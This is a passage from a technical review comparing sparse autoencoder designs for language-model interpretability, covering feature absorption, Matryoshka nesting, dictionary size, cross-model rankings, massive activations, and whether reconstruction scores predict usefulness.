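Training can reach this solution gradually. Let δ be the amount of s that the "snake" latent has taken over, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). With decoder directions of length 1, the penalty on "snake" is

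λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

which falls from 2λ at δ = 0 to 1.62λ at δ = 0.5 and 1.41λ at δ = 1. Every small increase in δ lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the directions, in which case the penalty falls from 2λ to λ. In their proof, the total saving is proportional to how often the two features occur together.

Replacing the L1 penalty with TopK doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. If k is 1, the readable SAE has to leave out either s or n on "snake", for a squared error of 1, while the SAE with absorption has no error. With a larger k, absorption frees a place for another latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

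Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with artificial activations made from four features. When the features occurred independently, a standard SAE learned one latent for each. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE merged both directions into the specific feature's latent, and the general feature's latent stayed off whenever the specific feature was present. A BatchTopK SAE did the same on a slightly larger set of features.

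Absorption can also be partial. When the group varied the strength of the general feature, the general latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1. This happens because the merged latent adds the two features in a fixed ratio, and the general latent corrects the difference. SAEBench's absorption test counts such cases, whereas the original 2024 measure counted only those in which the general latent was completely off.

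### Absorption in real dictionaries

In a Gemma Scope SAE for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", but a latent for that word did, about five times as strongly as the S latent normally fired. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the S latent's was, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the S latent normally does.

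The group then tested whether the language model was using this contribution. They asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, switching it off made almost no difference. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the latent for the whole word.

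Among hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 latents, absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. It also appeared in standard SAEs for two other small language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B.

Both absorption measures show more absorption in wider dictionaries, even though they have different weaknesses. The SAEBench version may pick up accidental overlaps between directions. The 2024 version is much stricter, since it requires a single latent whose removal affects the answer far more than removing any other, and its creators think it underestimates absorption. The effect of width is therefore unlikely to come from the loose settings of one test. However, both measures use only the first letters of words, and other concepts may behave differently.

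Absorption gets worse as the dictionary gets wider, probably because "snake" can absorb the S feature only if it has its own latent. A small dictionary has few latents for individual words, so the S latent has few exceptions. As the dictionary grows, more words get their own latents, and each can become another exception.

Raising L0 only partly solves the problem. The letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer words but also fired on more words starting with other letters. No SAE matched a linear classifier trained directly on the activations.

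Absorption also seems to affect editing. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the language model give the wrong first letter for a word by switching off the latent for the correct letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual strength. This worked better with 16,384 latents than with 65,536, and best at an L0 between about 75 and 150. The edits completely changed the model's answer for some words and had no effect on others, as we would expect if a latent for the whole word sometimes carries the letter. Larger dictionaries reconstruct better, so choosing the size by reconstruction score would have led to worse edits in this experiment.

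### Why nested dictionaries resist absorption

A Matryoshka SAE's loss includes the error of each smaller dictionary nested inside the full one. In the example, suppose the nested dictionaries have sizes 1 and 2, with the S latent first and the "snake" latent second. If the S latent fires on "snake", the smaller dictionary reconstructs only s and has an error of 1. The full dictionary has no error, so the total is 1. If the "snake" latent has absorbed the S feature, the S latent does not fire on "snake", so the smaller dictionary reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. The full dictionary still has no error, so the total is 2. An ordinary SAE has the same error in both cases, but the nested loss is higher with absorption.

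The general latent for S words belongs near the front, where it has to work without the specific latents that come later. Putting the "snake" latent first instead would leave the smaller dictionary with no latent for the other S words.

Nesting does not always prevent absorption. If both latents are inside the smallest nested dictionary, every reconstruction includes both of them, so absorption does not increase the error. This may be one reason why Matryoshka's absorption score still gets slightly worse with size. The pressure for sparsity can also favor absorption despite nesting. Absorption frees one place on "snake", and if another latent in that place would reduce the error by more than 1, the SAE would still do better by absorbing the feature.

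Avoiding absorption also makes reconstruction worse. A Matryoshka SAE that keeps the S latent on uses two active latents for "snake", while an ordinary SAE with absorption uses one and can use the other elsewhere. At the same L0, the Matryoshka SAE therefore has fewer latents left for the rest of the activation, which helps to explain why it ranked well below BatchTopK on loss recovered at low L0.

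Karvonen and colleagues also hypothesize that nesting explains Matryoshka's rising SCR scores, because a nested dictionary keeps broad latents as it adds narrow ones. The absorption results support this hypothesis more directly than the SCR results do, because absorption is the fault that nesting discourages.

### Whether any dictionary size is the right one

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the true features of a language model once the dictionary is large enough. If they did, we could compare the designs at that size. The study calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). It found that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the latents of large ones are often not atomic.

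Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by inserting latents from a larger one. This works because a reconstruction is a sum of contributions from individual latents. If an inserted latent reduces the reconstruction error, it adds something the smaller SAE lacked. If it increases the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

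Inserting every combination would take too long, so the group compared the latents' directions instead. In their GPT-2 SAEs, they counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were new compared with an SAE half the size. One of them fired on "make sure". On text where it fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE apparently lacked that feature, rather than just representing it coarsely.

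The remaining latents mostly covered the same information as latents in the smaller SAE. The group swapped them in for those latents, one cluster at a time. On average, this lowered both the error and L0, whereas adding new latents lowered the error but raised L0. By alternating the two steps, they gradually grew the dictionary from 768 latents to 12,288.

Some latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. The paper's example is a "blue square" latent that fires in place of separate latents for the color and the shape. This lowers L0 in the same way as a purple latent that replaces red and blue ones. It differs from absorption because color and shape are independent, so neither implies the other.

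To look for such combinations, the group trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words that start with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts closely resembled latents from an SAE with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2.

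The evidence that latents in larger SAEs are combinations of simpler parts is good but incomplete. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so much of what distinguishes them is not a sum of a few such parts. Some of the rest may be information that only the larger SAE captures. The count of new latents also depends on the similarity threshold, which the group set at 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B after looking at the data. They studied only these two language models, and none of their SAEs had more than 98,304 latents.

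Reconstruction scores show no natural stopping point either. The group's GPT-2 SAEs with 6,144 and 98,304 latents had almost the same L0, about 44, but the larger one had 30% less squared error (1.14 against 1.63) and recovered 0.980 of the loss instead of 0.965. Each doubling helped less than the one before, but the error was still falling at the largest size.

Leask and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task. The same advice applies to comparing designs, because a comparison at a single size may favor one design if their best sizes differ, even when L0 and the training data are the same.

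### When the best size depends on the design

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found such differences in image models. The researchers trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on activations from CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn images into vectors. The images were bird photographs labelled with details such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes from COCO labelled with the objects they contain.

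For each label, they chose up to three latents that together best picked out the images with that label, and computed the F1 score. A larger dictionary is more likely to match a label by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

They also tested whether the chosen latents responded to the details they were chosen for. An image-editing model changed one detail of a picture, such as making a plain belly striped, or removed one object. After the belly edit, the latents for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. The score adds the rates at which the right latents switch on and off, then subtracts changes in the wrong direction. If the right latents switched on in 40% of the pairs and off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score would be 0.7. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

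On the bird photographs with CLIP, the matching score peaked at 256 latents for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK. JumpReLU's score dipped at 256 latents and then rose as the dictionary grew to 4,096. TopK scored highest in the large dictionaries, so the ranking of the designs changed with size. But TopK's score on the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply, so its latents in large dictionaries matched the labels without responding reliably when the labelled detail changed. JumpReLU's score on the edited images stayed roughly level.

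On the everyday scenes, matching improved with size for every design and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Scores on the edited images then fell in larger dictionaries for BatchTopK and TopK, and for JumpReLU only at 4,096. Matryoshka's score kept rising until 2,048 latents and then levelled off. Matryoshka also held up best in larger dictionaries on language models, but here it scored lower overall than the other designs.

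Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but what counts as moderate depends on the data. They suggest that the everyday scenes needed more latents than the bird photographs because the scenes are more varied. The specific sizes don't apply to language models. Their largest dictionary was about as large as the smallest in SAEBench, and a design that performs best with 512 latents on bird photographs could perform best at a very different size on text.

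## What changes when the language model grows

A researcher who picks a design on a small language model to use on a large one relies on the fourth premise, that the designs rank in the same order on both. The evidence is fairly good for reconstruction, where four designs ranked in almost the same order on three models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. The evidence from the tests of usefulness is mixed. It is also hard to interpret, because a larger model often comes from a different family and has differently shaped activations, and either difference can change a ranking.

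### Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B

SAEBench compared the same seven designs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, which has more than ten times as many parameters. Karvonen and colleagues report that reconstruction trends were consistent between the two models. The tests that need labelled concepts (SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption) showed substantially different patterns. For example, Matryoshka had a large lead on SCR on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M.

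SAEBench's explanation is that these tests assume the language model has a robust representation of concepts such as spelling, professions and demographics, which a small model may lack. SAEBench therefore bases its main comparisons on Gemma, as the better guide to real use. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the main ranking of designs comes from a single language model.

### Four designs on three language models

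In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They mainly studied how much training data an SAE needs, but their published scores for SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens also allow a comparison of the designs.

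The table gives those scores for dictionaries of 65,536 latents. For Gemma and Qwen, it uses the sparser of the two settings that all four designs roughly share. On Pythia, the SAEs' actual L0 values were far from their targets (a target of 160 gave values between 362 and 410), so the table uses the SAEs whose actual values were closest to each other. Higher is better in every column after L0.

| Language model | Design | L0 | Loss recovered | 1 − absorption | Automated interpretability | SCR top-20 | TPP top-20 | Sparse probing, k = 1 |
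|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 362 | 0.970 | 0.894 | 0.778 | −0.271 | 0.156 | 0.721 |
| | JumpReLU | 410 | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.739 | 0.046 | 0.184 | 0.719 |
| | Matryoshka | 379 | 0.966 | 0.924 | 0.740 | −0.386 | 0.180 | 0.722 |
| | ReLU | 408 | 0.919 | 0.288 | 0.717 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 81 | 0.990 | 0.750 | 0.831 | 0.261 | 0.019 | 0.731 |
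| | JumpReLU | 83 | 0.990 | 0.729 | 0.813 | 0.255 | 0.022 | 0.718 |
| | Matryoshka | 80 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.820 | 0.433 | 0.091 | 0.782 |
| | ReLU | 107 | 0.979 | 0.482 | 0.844 | 0.146 | 0.007 | 0.776 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 87 | 0.989 | 0.880 | 0.866 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.669 |
| | JumpReLU | 88 | 0.987 | 0.833 | 0.867 | 0.206 | 0.132 | 0.672 |
| | Matryoshka | 86 | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.850 | 0.372 | 0.314 | 0.705 |
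| | ReLU | 112 | 0.977 | 0.394 | 0.870 | 0.086 | 0.211 | 0.711 |

The order by loss recovered is BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, ReLU on both Pythia and Qwen. It is the same on Gemma, except that BatchTopK and JumpReLU tie. SAEBench also reports this order for these four designs.

ReLU clearly ranks last on all three models. Its reconstructions reduce the language model's performance about twice as much as BatchTopK's do on Gemma and Qwen, and about 2.7 times as much on Pythia, even though the ReLU SAEs have more active latents.

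The gaps among the other three designs are tiny. On Gemma, BatchTopK leads Matryoshka by 0.003, which is two rounding steps in the evaluation code. The Qwen scores appear to move in similar steps. At the denser setting, the three designs tie on Gemma and differ by at most 0.002 on Qwen. The agreement between models is therefore better evidence for ReLU's rank than for the order of the other three.

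The absorption ranking is the same on all three models, with Matryoshka first, then BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU. At the denser setting, Matryoshka stays first and ReLU last on Gemma and Qwen, although JumpReLU overtakes BatchTopK on Qwen. The ranking is less consistent on Pythia with smaller dictionaries. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 200, JumpReLU scored 0.967, BatchTopK 0.911 and Matryoshka 0.904, so Matryoshka's advantage on Pythia may depend on a wide dictionary.

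Several of the other differences are too small to interpret. For sparse probing with one latent, the four designs on Pythia are within 0.012 of each other, well below Chanin's threshold of 0.035. Matryoshka and ReLU are ahead of the other two by slightly more than that threshold on Gemma and by about the threshold on Qwen. ReLU is never clearly behind on this test, despite its poor reconstructions.

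ReLU has the highest automated interpretability score on Gemma and Qwen, but its lead over the runner-up is below the 0.016 threshold. On Pythia it ranks last by a reliable margin. This may be due to L0 rather than the model, since the Pythia SAEs have over four times as many active latents as the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, and denser SAEs are usually harder to interpret.

Raw scores mean little across models. In TPP, for example, the classifiers that the test relies on differ between models, so BatchTopK's scores of 0.019 on Gemma and 0.247 on Qwen don't mean that it separates concepts 13 times better on Qwen. Karvonen's group illustrated the problem by comparing TopK SAEs for Pythia-1B with TopK SAEs for a copy of the model with random, untrained weights, and the SAEs for the untrained copy had higher TPP scores. Only the order of designs within each model is worth comparing, and even that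 is uncertain for TPP, because Matryoshka's leads over the runner-up on Gemma and Qwen are only just above the smallest reliable difference of about 0.063.

### Why the SCR order reverses on Pythia

The rankings differ most between models on SCR. Matryoshka comes first on Gemma and Qwen but last on Pythia, where it scores −0.386. A negative score means zeroing the latents for the unwanted cue lowered the biased classifier's accuracy. If that accuracy started at 0.65 and a classifier trained on the right concept reached 0.90, a score of −0.386 would mean the biased classifier fell to about 0.55.

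Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that a small model represents the tested concepts weakly. This is plausible partly because SCR divides the change in accuracy by the gap between the two classifiers' accuracies. With accuracies of 0.65 and 0.90, a fall of 0.04 gives a score of −0.16. If the small model represents professions so weakly that the second classifier reaches only 0.75, the same fall gives −0.40. Weak representation of a concept would therefore exaggerate both helpful and harmful effects.

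But there is little direct evidence that Pythia-160M represents these concepts too weakly. Spelling is one of the concepts the group mentioned, yet Matryoshka still leads in Pythia's wide dictionaries on absorption, which is tested with the first letters of words. That test skips words that a classifier on the raw activations gets wrong, so a weak representation may affect its scores less than it affects SCR scores. Single-latent probing scores on Pythia are also about as high as on the larger models. On Pythia-1B, Karvonen's group found that classifiers trained on the raw activations were 94% accurate on the probing tasks, compared with 84% for the untrained copy. Accuracy could be lower on Pythia-160M, which is about a sixth of that size.

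Alternatively, SCR itself may be at fault. Random variation between runs is an unlikely cause, because Matryoshka trails JumpReLU by 0.43 on Pythia, far more than the smallest reliable difference for SCR top-10 (0.031). A systematic fault is more likely. Ghosh and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents for Pythia. As its training data grew from 5 million to 500 million tokens, its loss-recovered score rose from 0.946 to 0.961 and its interpretability score from 0.733 to 0.802, but its SCR score fell from 0.19 to −0.18. Chanin advised against using SCR because of a similar decline during training.

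Density may also contribute to the contrast between models. For each of the three designs other than ReLU, Ghosh and colleagues trained a sparser and a denser SAE at two dictionary sizes on Pythia. The denser SAE had the lower SCR score in five of those six pairs. In the larger dictionaries on Gemma and Qwen, the denser SAE scored lower for all three designs. The Pythia SAEs were much denser than intended, so differences in L0 could explain part of the contrast. They probably don't explain all of it, because SAEBench aimed for L0 values as low as 20 on Pythia and still found no advantage for nesting.

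Nesting may also help more in larger models. We might then expect the advantage to keep growing, but Matryoshka's SCR lead over the runner-up is 0.17 on both Gemma and Qwen. The benefit could still appear between 160 million and 2 billion parameters and then level off. To find out, researchers would have to compare the designs at the same actual L0 on several sizes of one model family.

A fault in SCR, perhaps made worse by weak concepts, is the most likely explanation on current evidence. The Pythia results are therefore weak evidence that Matryoshka's advantages depend on model size, but they do give reason not to choose a design by its SCR score on a very small model.

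### Scores from a test that may not work

RAVEL can't help settle the question. Ghosh and colleagues say that SAEBench supports RAVEL and unlearning only for Gemma, and that they couldn't use either test on Pythia or Qwen. Their tables nevertheless include RAVEL scores for Pythia, all between 0.48 and 0.51 regardless of design, dictionary size, sparsity or amount of training data. The Gemma scores for fully trained SAEs with the wide dictionaries range from 0.57 to 0.68.

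An intervention that changes nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Isolation, which averages to 0.5. The Pythia scores are all close to this value, so the test probably didn't measure editing at all. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that the designs are equally good at editing small models.

### Model size and model family

The three models in the table each come from a different developer, so differences between the models may have nothing to do with size. Ghosh and colleagues also took activations from a different layer in each model, which is unavoidable when the models have different numbers of layers.

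Karvonen and colleagues found that widening Gemma Scope's dictionaries had the same effects on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which suggests that these trade-offs hold across at least a fourfold increase in model size within one family. But the dictionaries were all JumpReLU SAEs, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the order of designs holds as well.

How well two scores agree can also vary between models without steadily rising or falling with model size. Wang and colleagues compared rankings by interpretability with rankings by steering success. The two agreed more on Qwen-2.5-3B than on the smaller Gemma-2-2B or the larger Gemma-2-9B, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

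### The amount of training data

Collecting activations from a large language model takes more compute than collecting them from a small one, so it would be useful to know whether fewer activations are enough to train an SAE. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared these with SAEs trained on 500 million. In most of these experiments they chose the activations at random.

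Reconstruction needed surprisingly little data. With 5 million activations, the average loss recovered on Gemma was 0.007 below the full-data score for BatchTopK SAEs and 0.005 below it for ReLU SAEs. With 25 or 50 million, the gap was 0.002 for both, which is about one rounding step.

The ranking of designs on the other tests was less stable. The table shows how two scores changed between 5 million and 500 million activations, for the same designs and sparsity settings as before.

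| Design | Gemma-2-2B, 1 − absorption | Gemma-2-2B, SCR top-20 | Qwen3-8B, 1 − absorption | Qwen3-8B, SCR top-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.925 → 0.980 | 0.399 → 0.433 | 0.982 → 0.974 | 0.290 → 0.372 |
| BatchTopK | 0.899 → 0.750 | 0.330 → 0.261 | 0.974 → 0.880 | 0.282 → 0.180 |
| JumpReLU | 0.873 → 0.729 | 0.369 → 0.255 | 0.990 → 0.833 | 0.336 → 0.206 |
| ReLU | 0.588 → 0.482 | 0.144 → 0.146 | 0.599 → 0.394 | 0.124 → 0.086 |

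With 5 million activations, Matryoshka barely leads on Gemma, and on Qwen it trails JumpReLU on both tests. With 500 million, it has a large lead on SCR on both models. Its scores change less than those of BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which mostly get worse with more data. Matryoshka's advantage therefore seems to come largely from avoiding the decline that the other designs show during training. The absorption scores are better evidence for this, since SCR has a known tendency to fall with training.

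Training a large model's SAEs on less data to save compute might shrink Matryoshka's lead, and researchers could easily mistake this for an effect of model size.

However, each score in the table comes from a single SAE, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Ghosh and colleagues ran paired statistical tests for ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma. The pairs covered different sparsities and dictionary sizes. The increase in absorption between 5 million and 500 million activations was significant for ReLU, which had 12 pairs, but not for BatchTopK, which had four.

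The paper's description of training is also inconsistent. It says that every SAE was trained for the same number of steps, but also that each selected activation was used only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations would last about 2,400 steps and 500 million about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. If the number of steps was the same, using less data would reduce the compute needed to collect activations but not the compute needed to train the SAE.

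### Similar scores from different latents

SAEs with similar reconstruction scores can have quite different latents. Ghosh's group measured this by pairing each latent in a small-data SAE one-to-one with a latent in the 500-million SAE, choosing the pairs to maximize total cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions, and counted a latent as matched only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

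For BatchTopK on Gemma, the share of matched latents rose from 2.2% with 5 million activations to 28.9% with 50 million. Even with 5 million, the two pairings agreed on a partner for 67% of latents. Most latents therefore had a recognisable counterpart, but it usually pointed in a noticeably different direction. Its description could also differ, as in one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, where the latent trained on less data responded to medical terms and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

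ReLU had more matched latents than BatchTopK on all three models:

| Language model | BatchTopK, 5M → 50M activations | ReLU, 5M → 50M activations |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.7% → 14.9% | 23.5% → 32.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2% → 28.9% | 28.4% → 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% → 18.2% | 18.6% → 29.5% |

These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how well two SAEs trained on 500 million activations would match each other. If SAEs trained from different seeds share only about 30% of their latents, as Paulo and Belrose found, 28.9% may be close to the most we could expect. But these SAEs may have started from the same initial weights, which would make matching easier. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the initial weights had been different.

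Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows without limit, an SAE trained on a fixed share of it learns the same latents as an SAE trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds a best solution and that all the best solutions have the same latents, apart from their order. The second assumption can fail badly for some designs.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few entries of the activation take extremely large values on a small number of tokens, often including the first. These values, called massive activations, help the model create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of what they mean. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns, and that the effect depends on both the language model and the SAE design.

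Because these values are so large, most of the variation between activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the study's ten models, which ranged from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

An SAE could represent PC1 with one latent pointing along it, or with two latents that each point 60° away from it on opposite sides. To reconstruct a point at distance a along PC1, each latent in the pair fires at strength a and contributes a/2 along PC1, and their sideways parts cancel. Both options reconstruct the point exactly, so TopK doesn't favor the single latent as long as the code uses at most k latents. There are infinitely many such pairs, so different training runs can end up with different ones. An L1 penalty does favor the single latent, because its total strength is a and the pair's is 2a.

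These latents also look more important than they are. Switching off one of the pair removes half of the PC1 component and leaves the other latent's component outside PC1 uncancelled. The squared error is then a², three quarters of it outside PC1. This can make the language model's predictions much worse, even though the latent may not represent any concept by itself.

To find out how often this happens, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from several random seeds and ranked their latents by how much switching each one off increased the language model's prediction loss. They then checked how many of the top 50 had a counterpart in another run, meaning a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original's. The table shows the average percentage for five designs. Each dictionary had four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and the target L0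 was 64.

| Language model | Variance on PC1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
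| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |

This measures the reproducibility of the latents that seem most important, not reconstruction or usefulness. ReLU ranks first on every model except Llama, where it trails the gated SAE by one latent in 50. TopK ranks last on the six models where PC1 accounts for more than 90% of the variance, but second or tied for second on the two Gemma models.

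Model size explains little of this pattern. TopK does equally badly on GPT-2, one of the smallest models in the table, and Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the largest. Within the Pythia family, ReLU stays first and TopK last while the model grows more than fortyfold. Kendall's τ between the rankings on Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B is 0.6, and both pairs that swap places involve the gated SAE, whose result on Pythia-6.9B was sensitive to the exact sparsity setting. The Pythia and Qwen results contradict the idea that TopK becomes reproducible as models grow, which a comparison of only GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B might suggest.

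Two experiments support the PC1 explanation. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on latent strengths to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of top latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. They also removed PC1 from the activations before training and added it back after reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised TopK's score from 6% to 98%, compared with 99% for ReLU, so PC1 accounted for almost all of the gap between the two designs.

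The layer matters as well as the model. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component accounted for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents in the TopK autoencoders recurred without any correction. Llama's intermediate scores are probably due to its massive activations occurring almost only on the first token.

Removing PC1 has much less effect on concept detection. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 latents for each of four text-classification tasks, and removing PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point on every model. Massive activations are therefore a serious problem for picking out the most important latents, but they probably don't explain why probing scores differ between designs.

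They should also have less influence on the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained, because that training code removes the special token at the start of each text and discards activations whose norm is more than ten times a reference value.

### Why explained variance is not comparable across models

Many papers report fidelity as explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Massive activations make a score of 99% much easier to reach on some language models than on others.

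Let w be PC1's share of the variance. The unexplained share of the total, U, is a weighted average of the unexplained shares along PC1 and everywhere else:

U = w × U_PC1 + (1 − w) × U_rest

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and U is about (1 − w) × U_rest. Delisle and Tan found that this approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on all the models they measured.

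Suppose two SAEs, trained on different models, each fail to explain 20% of the variance outside PC1. Total explained variance is 94% if PC1 has 70% of the variance, as in Gemma-2-9B, and 99.98% if PC1 has 99.9%, as in Qwen-2.5-7B. The second SAE looks far better, although both explain the same share of the variance outside PC1. The real SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

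Within one model, w is the same for every design, so the ranking by explained variance should usually hold. But the differences between designs can become very small. Removing PC1 before training reduced the remaining error on Qwen-2.5-7B by about a third, but an improvement of that size raises total explained variance by only about 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to show when results are rounded to one decimal place.

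The choice of tokens and the scaling of activations also affect the score. Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations also occur elsewhere. For an SAE that OpenAI released for GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total unexplained share on the original activations. After they normalised each activation as OpenAI had done in training, the ratio was 1.03.

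Loss recovered avoids this problem because it measures the language model's predictions, but it still depends on how much damage zeroing the activation does, which can differ between models. Researchers can report the error outside PC1 separately for explained variance, and the increase in loss itself for loss recovered. However, the same increase in loss may matter more for a model that predicts text well than for one that predicts it badly.

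## Whether better proxy scores mean more useful dictionaries

The fifth premise is that SAEs that reconstruct better are more useful. Most researchers care about reconstruction only because they expect this to be true. The evidence supports it for large differences in reconstruction, since SAEs that reconstruct very badly usually do badly at other things too. But among the leading designs, rankings by reconstruction poorly predict rankings on probing, editing or steering.

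### Where the rankings disagree

Matryoshka shows the clearest mismatch in SAEBench between proxy score and usefulness. At low L0 it ranks fifth of seven designs on loss recovered, but Karvonen and colleagues report that it does best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) when L0 is between 40 and 200. Chanin's audit found SCR and TPP unreliable, but Matryoshka still leads on the other three. Its advantage often disappears when L0 is above 200.

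This might be a special case, since the nested loss gives up some reconstruction on purpose, but SAEBench has two other mismatches that don't involve nesting. Gated SAEs recover more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs, yet p-annealing SAEs consistently have less absorption. ReLU SAEs reconstruct worst of all, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 score best of any design on one-latent probing. ReLU SAEs also do about as well as the others on unlearning.

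The reversal was even sharper in the scores that Ghosh and colleagues published for Qwen3-8B, where the four designs ranked in exactly opposite orders by loss recovered and by one-latent probing (τ = −1). This result is suggestive at best, because a full reversal of four designs happens by chance one time in 24 and the probing gaps were close to the noise threshold.

The best level of sparsity also differs by test. Automated interpretability scores are often better at low L0. TPP and RAVEL scores are best when L0 is above 400, and sparse probing and SCR scores sometimes peak in between. A fair test of whether reconstruction predicts usefulness therefore has to compare SAEs with the same L0.

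### How a wrong dictionary can reconstruct better

Of two SAEs with the same L0, the one with better reconstruction can have worse features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when L0 is lower than the number of true features active on an average token. The SAE then can't represent every active feature separately, and it can reduce the resulting error by mixing features that tend to occur together.

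Suppose feature A has its own latent but the SAE has no room for feature B, which has strength 1 and occurs on 40% of tokens. The SAE's constant offset can supply B's average, 0.4, on every token. This leaves a squared error of 0.24 along B's direction. Now suppose that A also occurs on 40% of tokens, and that B is present on 70% of the tokens with A and 20% of those without it. The SAE can lower the offset to 0.2 and add half a unit of B to the direction of A's latent. It then predicts 0.7 when A is present and 0.2 when it is absent, and the error falls to

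0.4 × (0.7 × 0.3) + 0.6 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.18

The reconstruction has improved, but steering with A's latent now also adds some of B. If B is rarer when A is present (10% of tokens with A and 60% of those without), the best solution subtracts half a unit of B, and the error is again 0.18. A's latent stays free of B only when A and B are independent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found both effects in artificial activations with five features, with two active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. When they started a second SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution. The latents for four of the features each picked up a component of the fifth, which was positive when the fifth tended to occur with the other four and negative when it tended not to.

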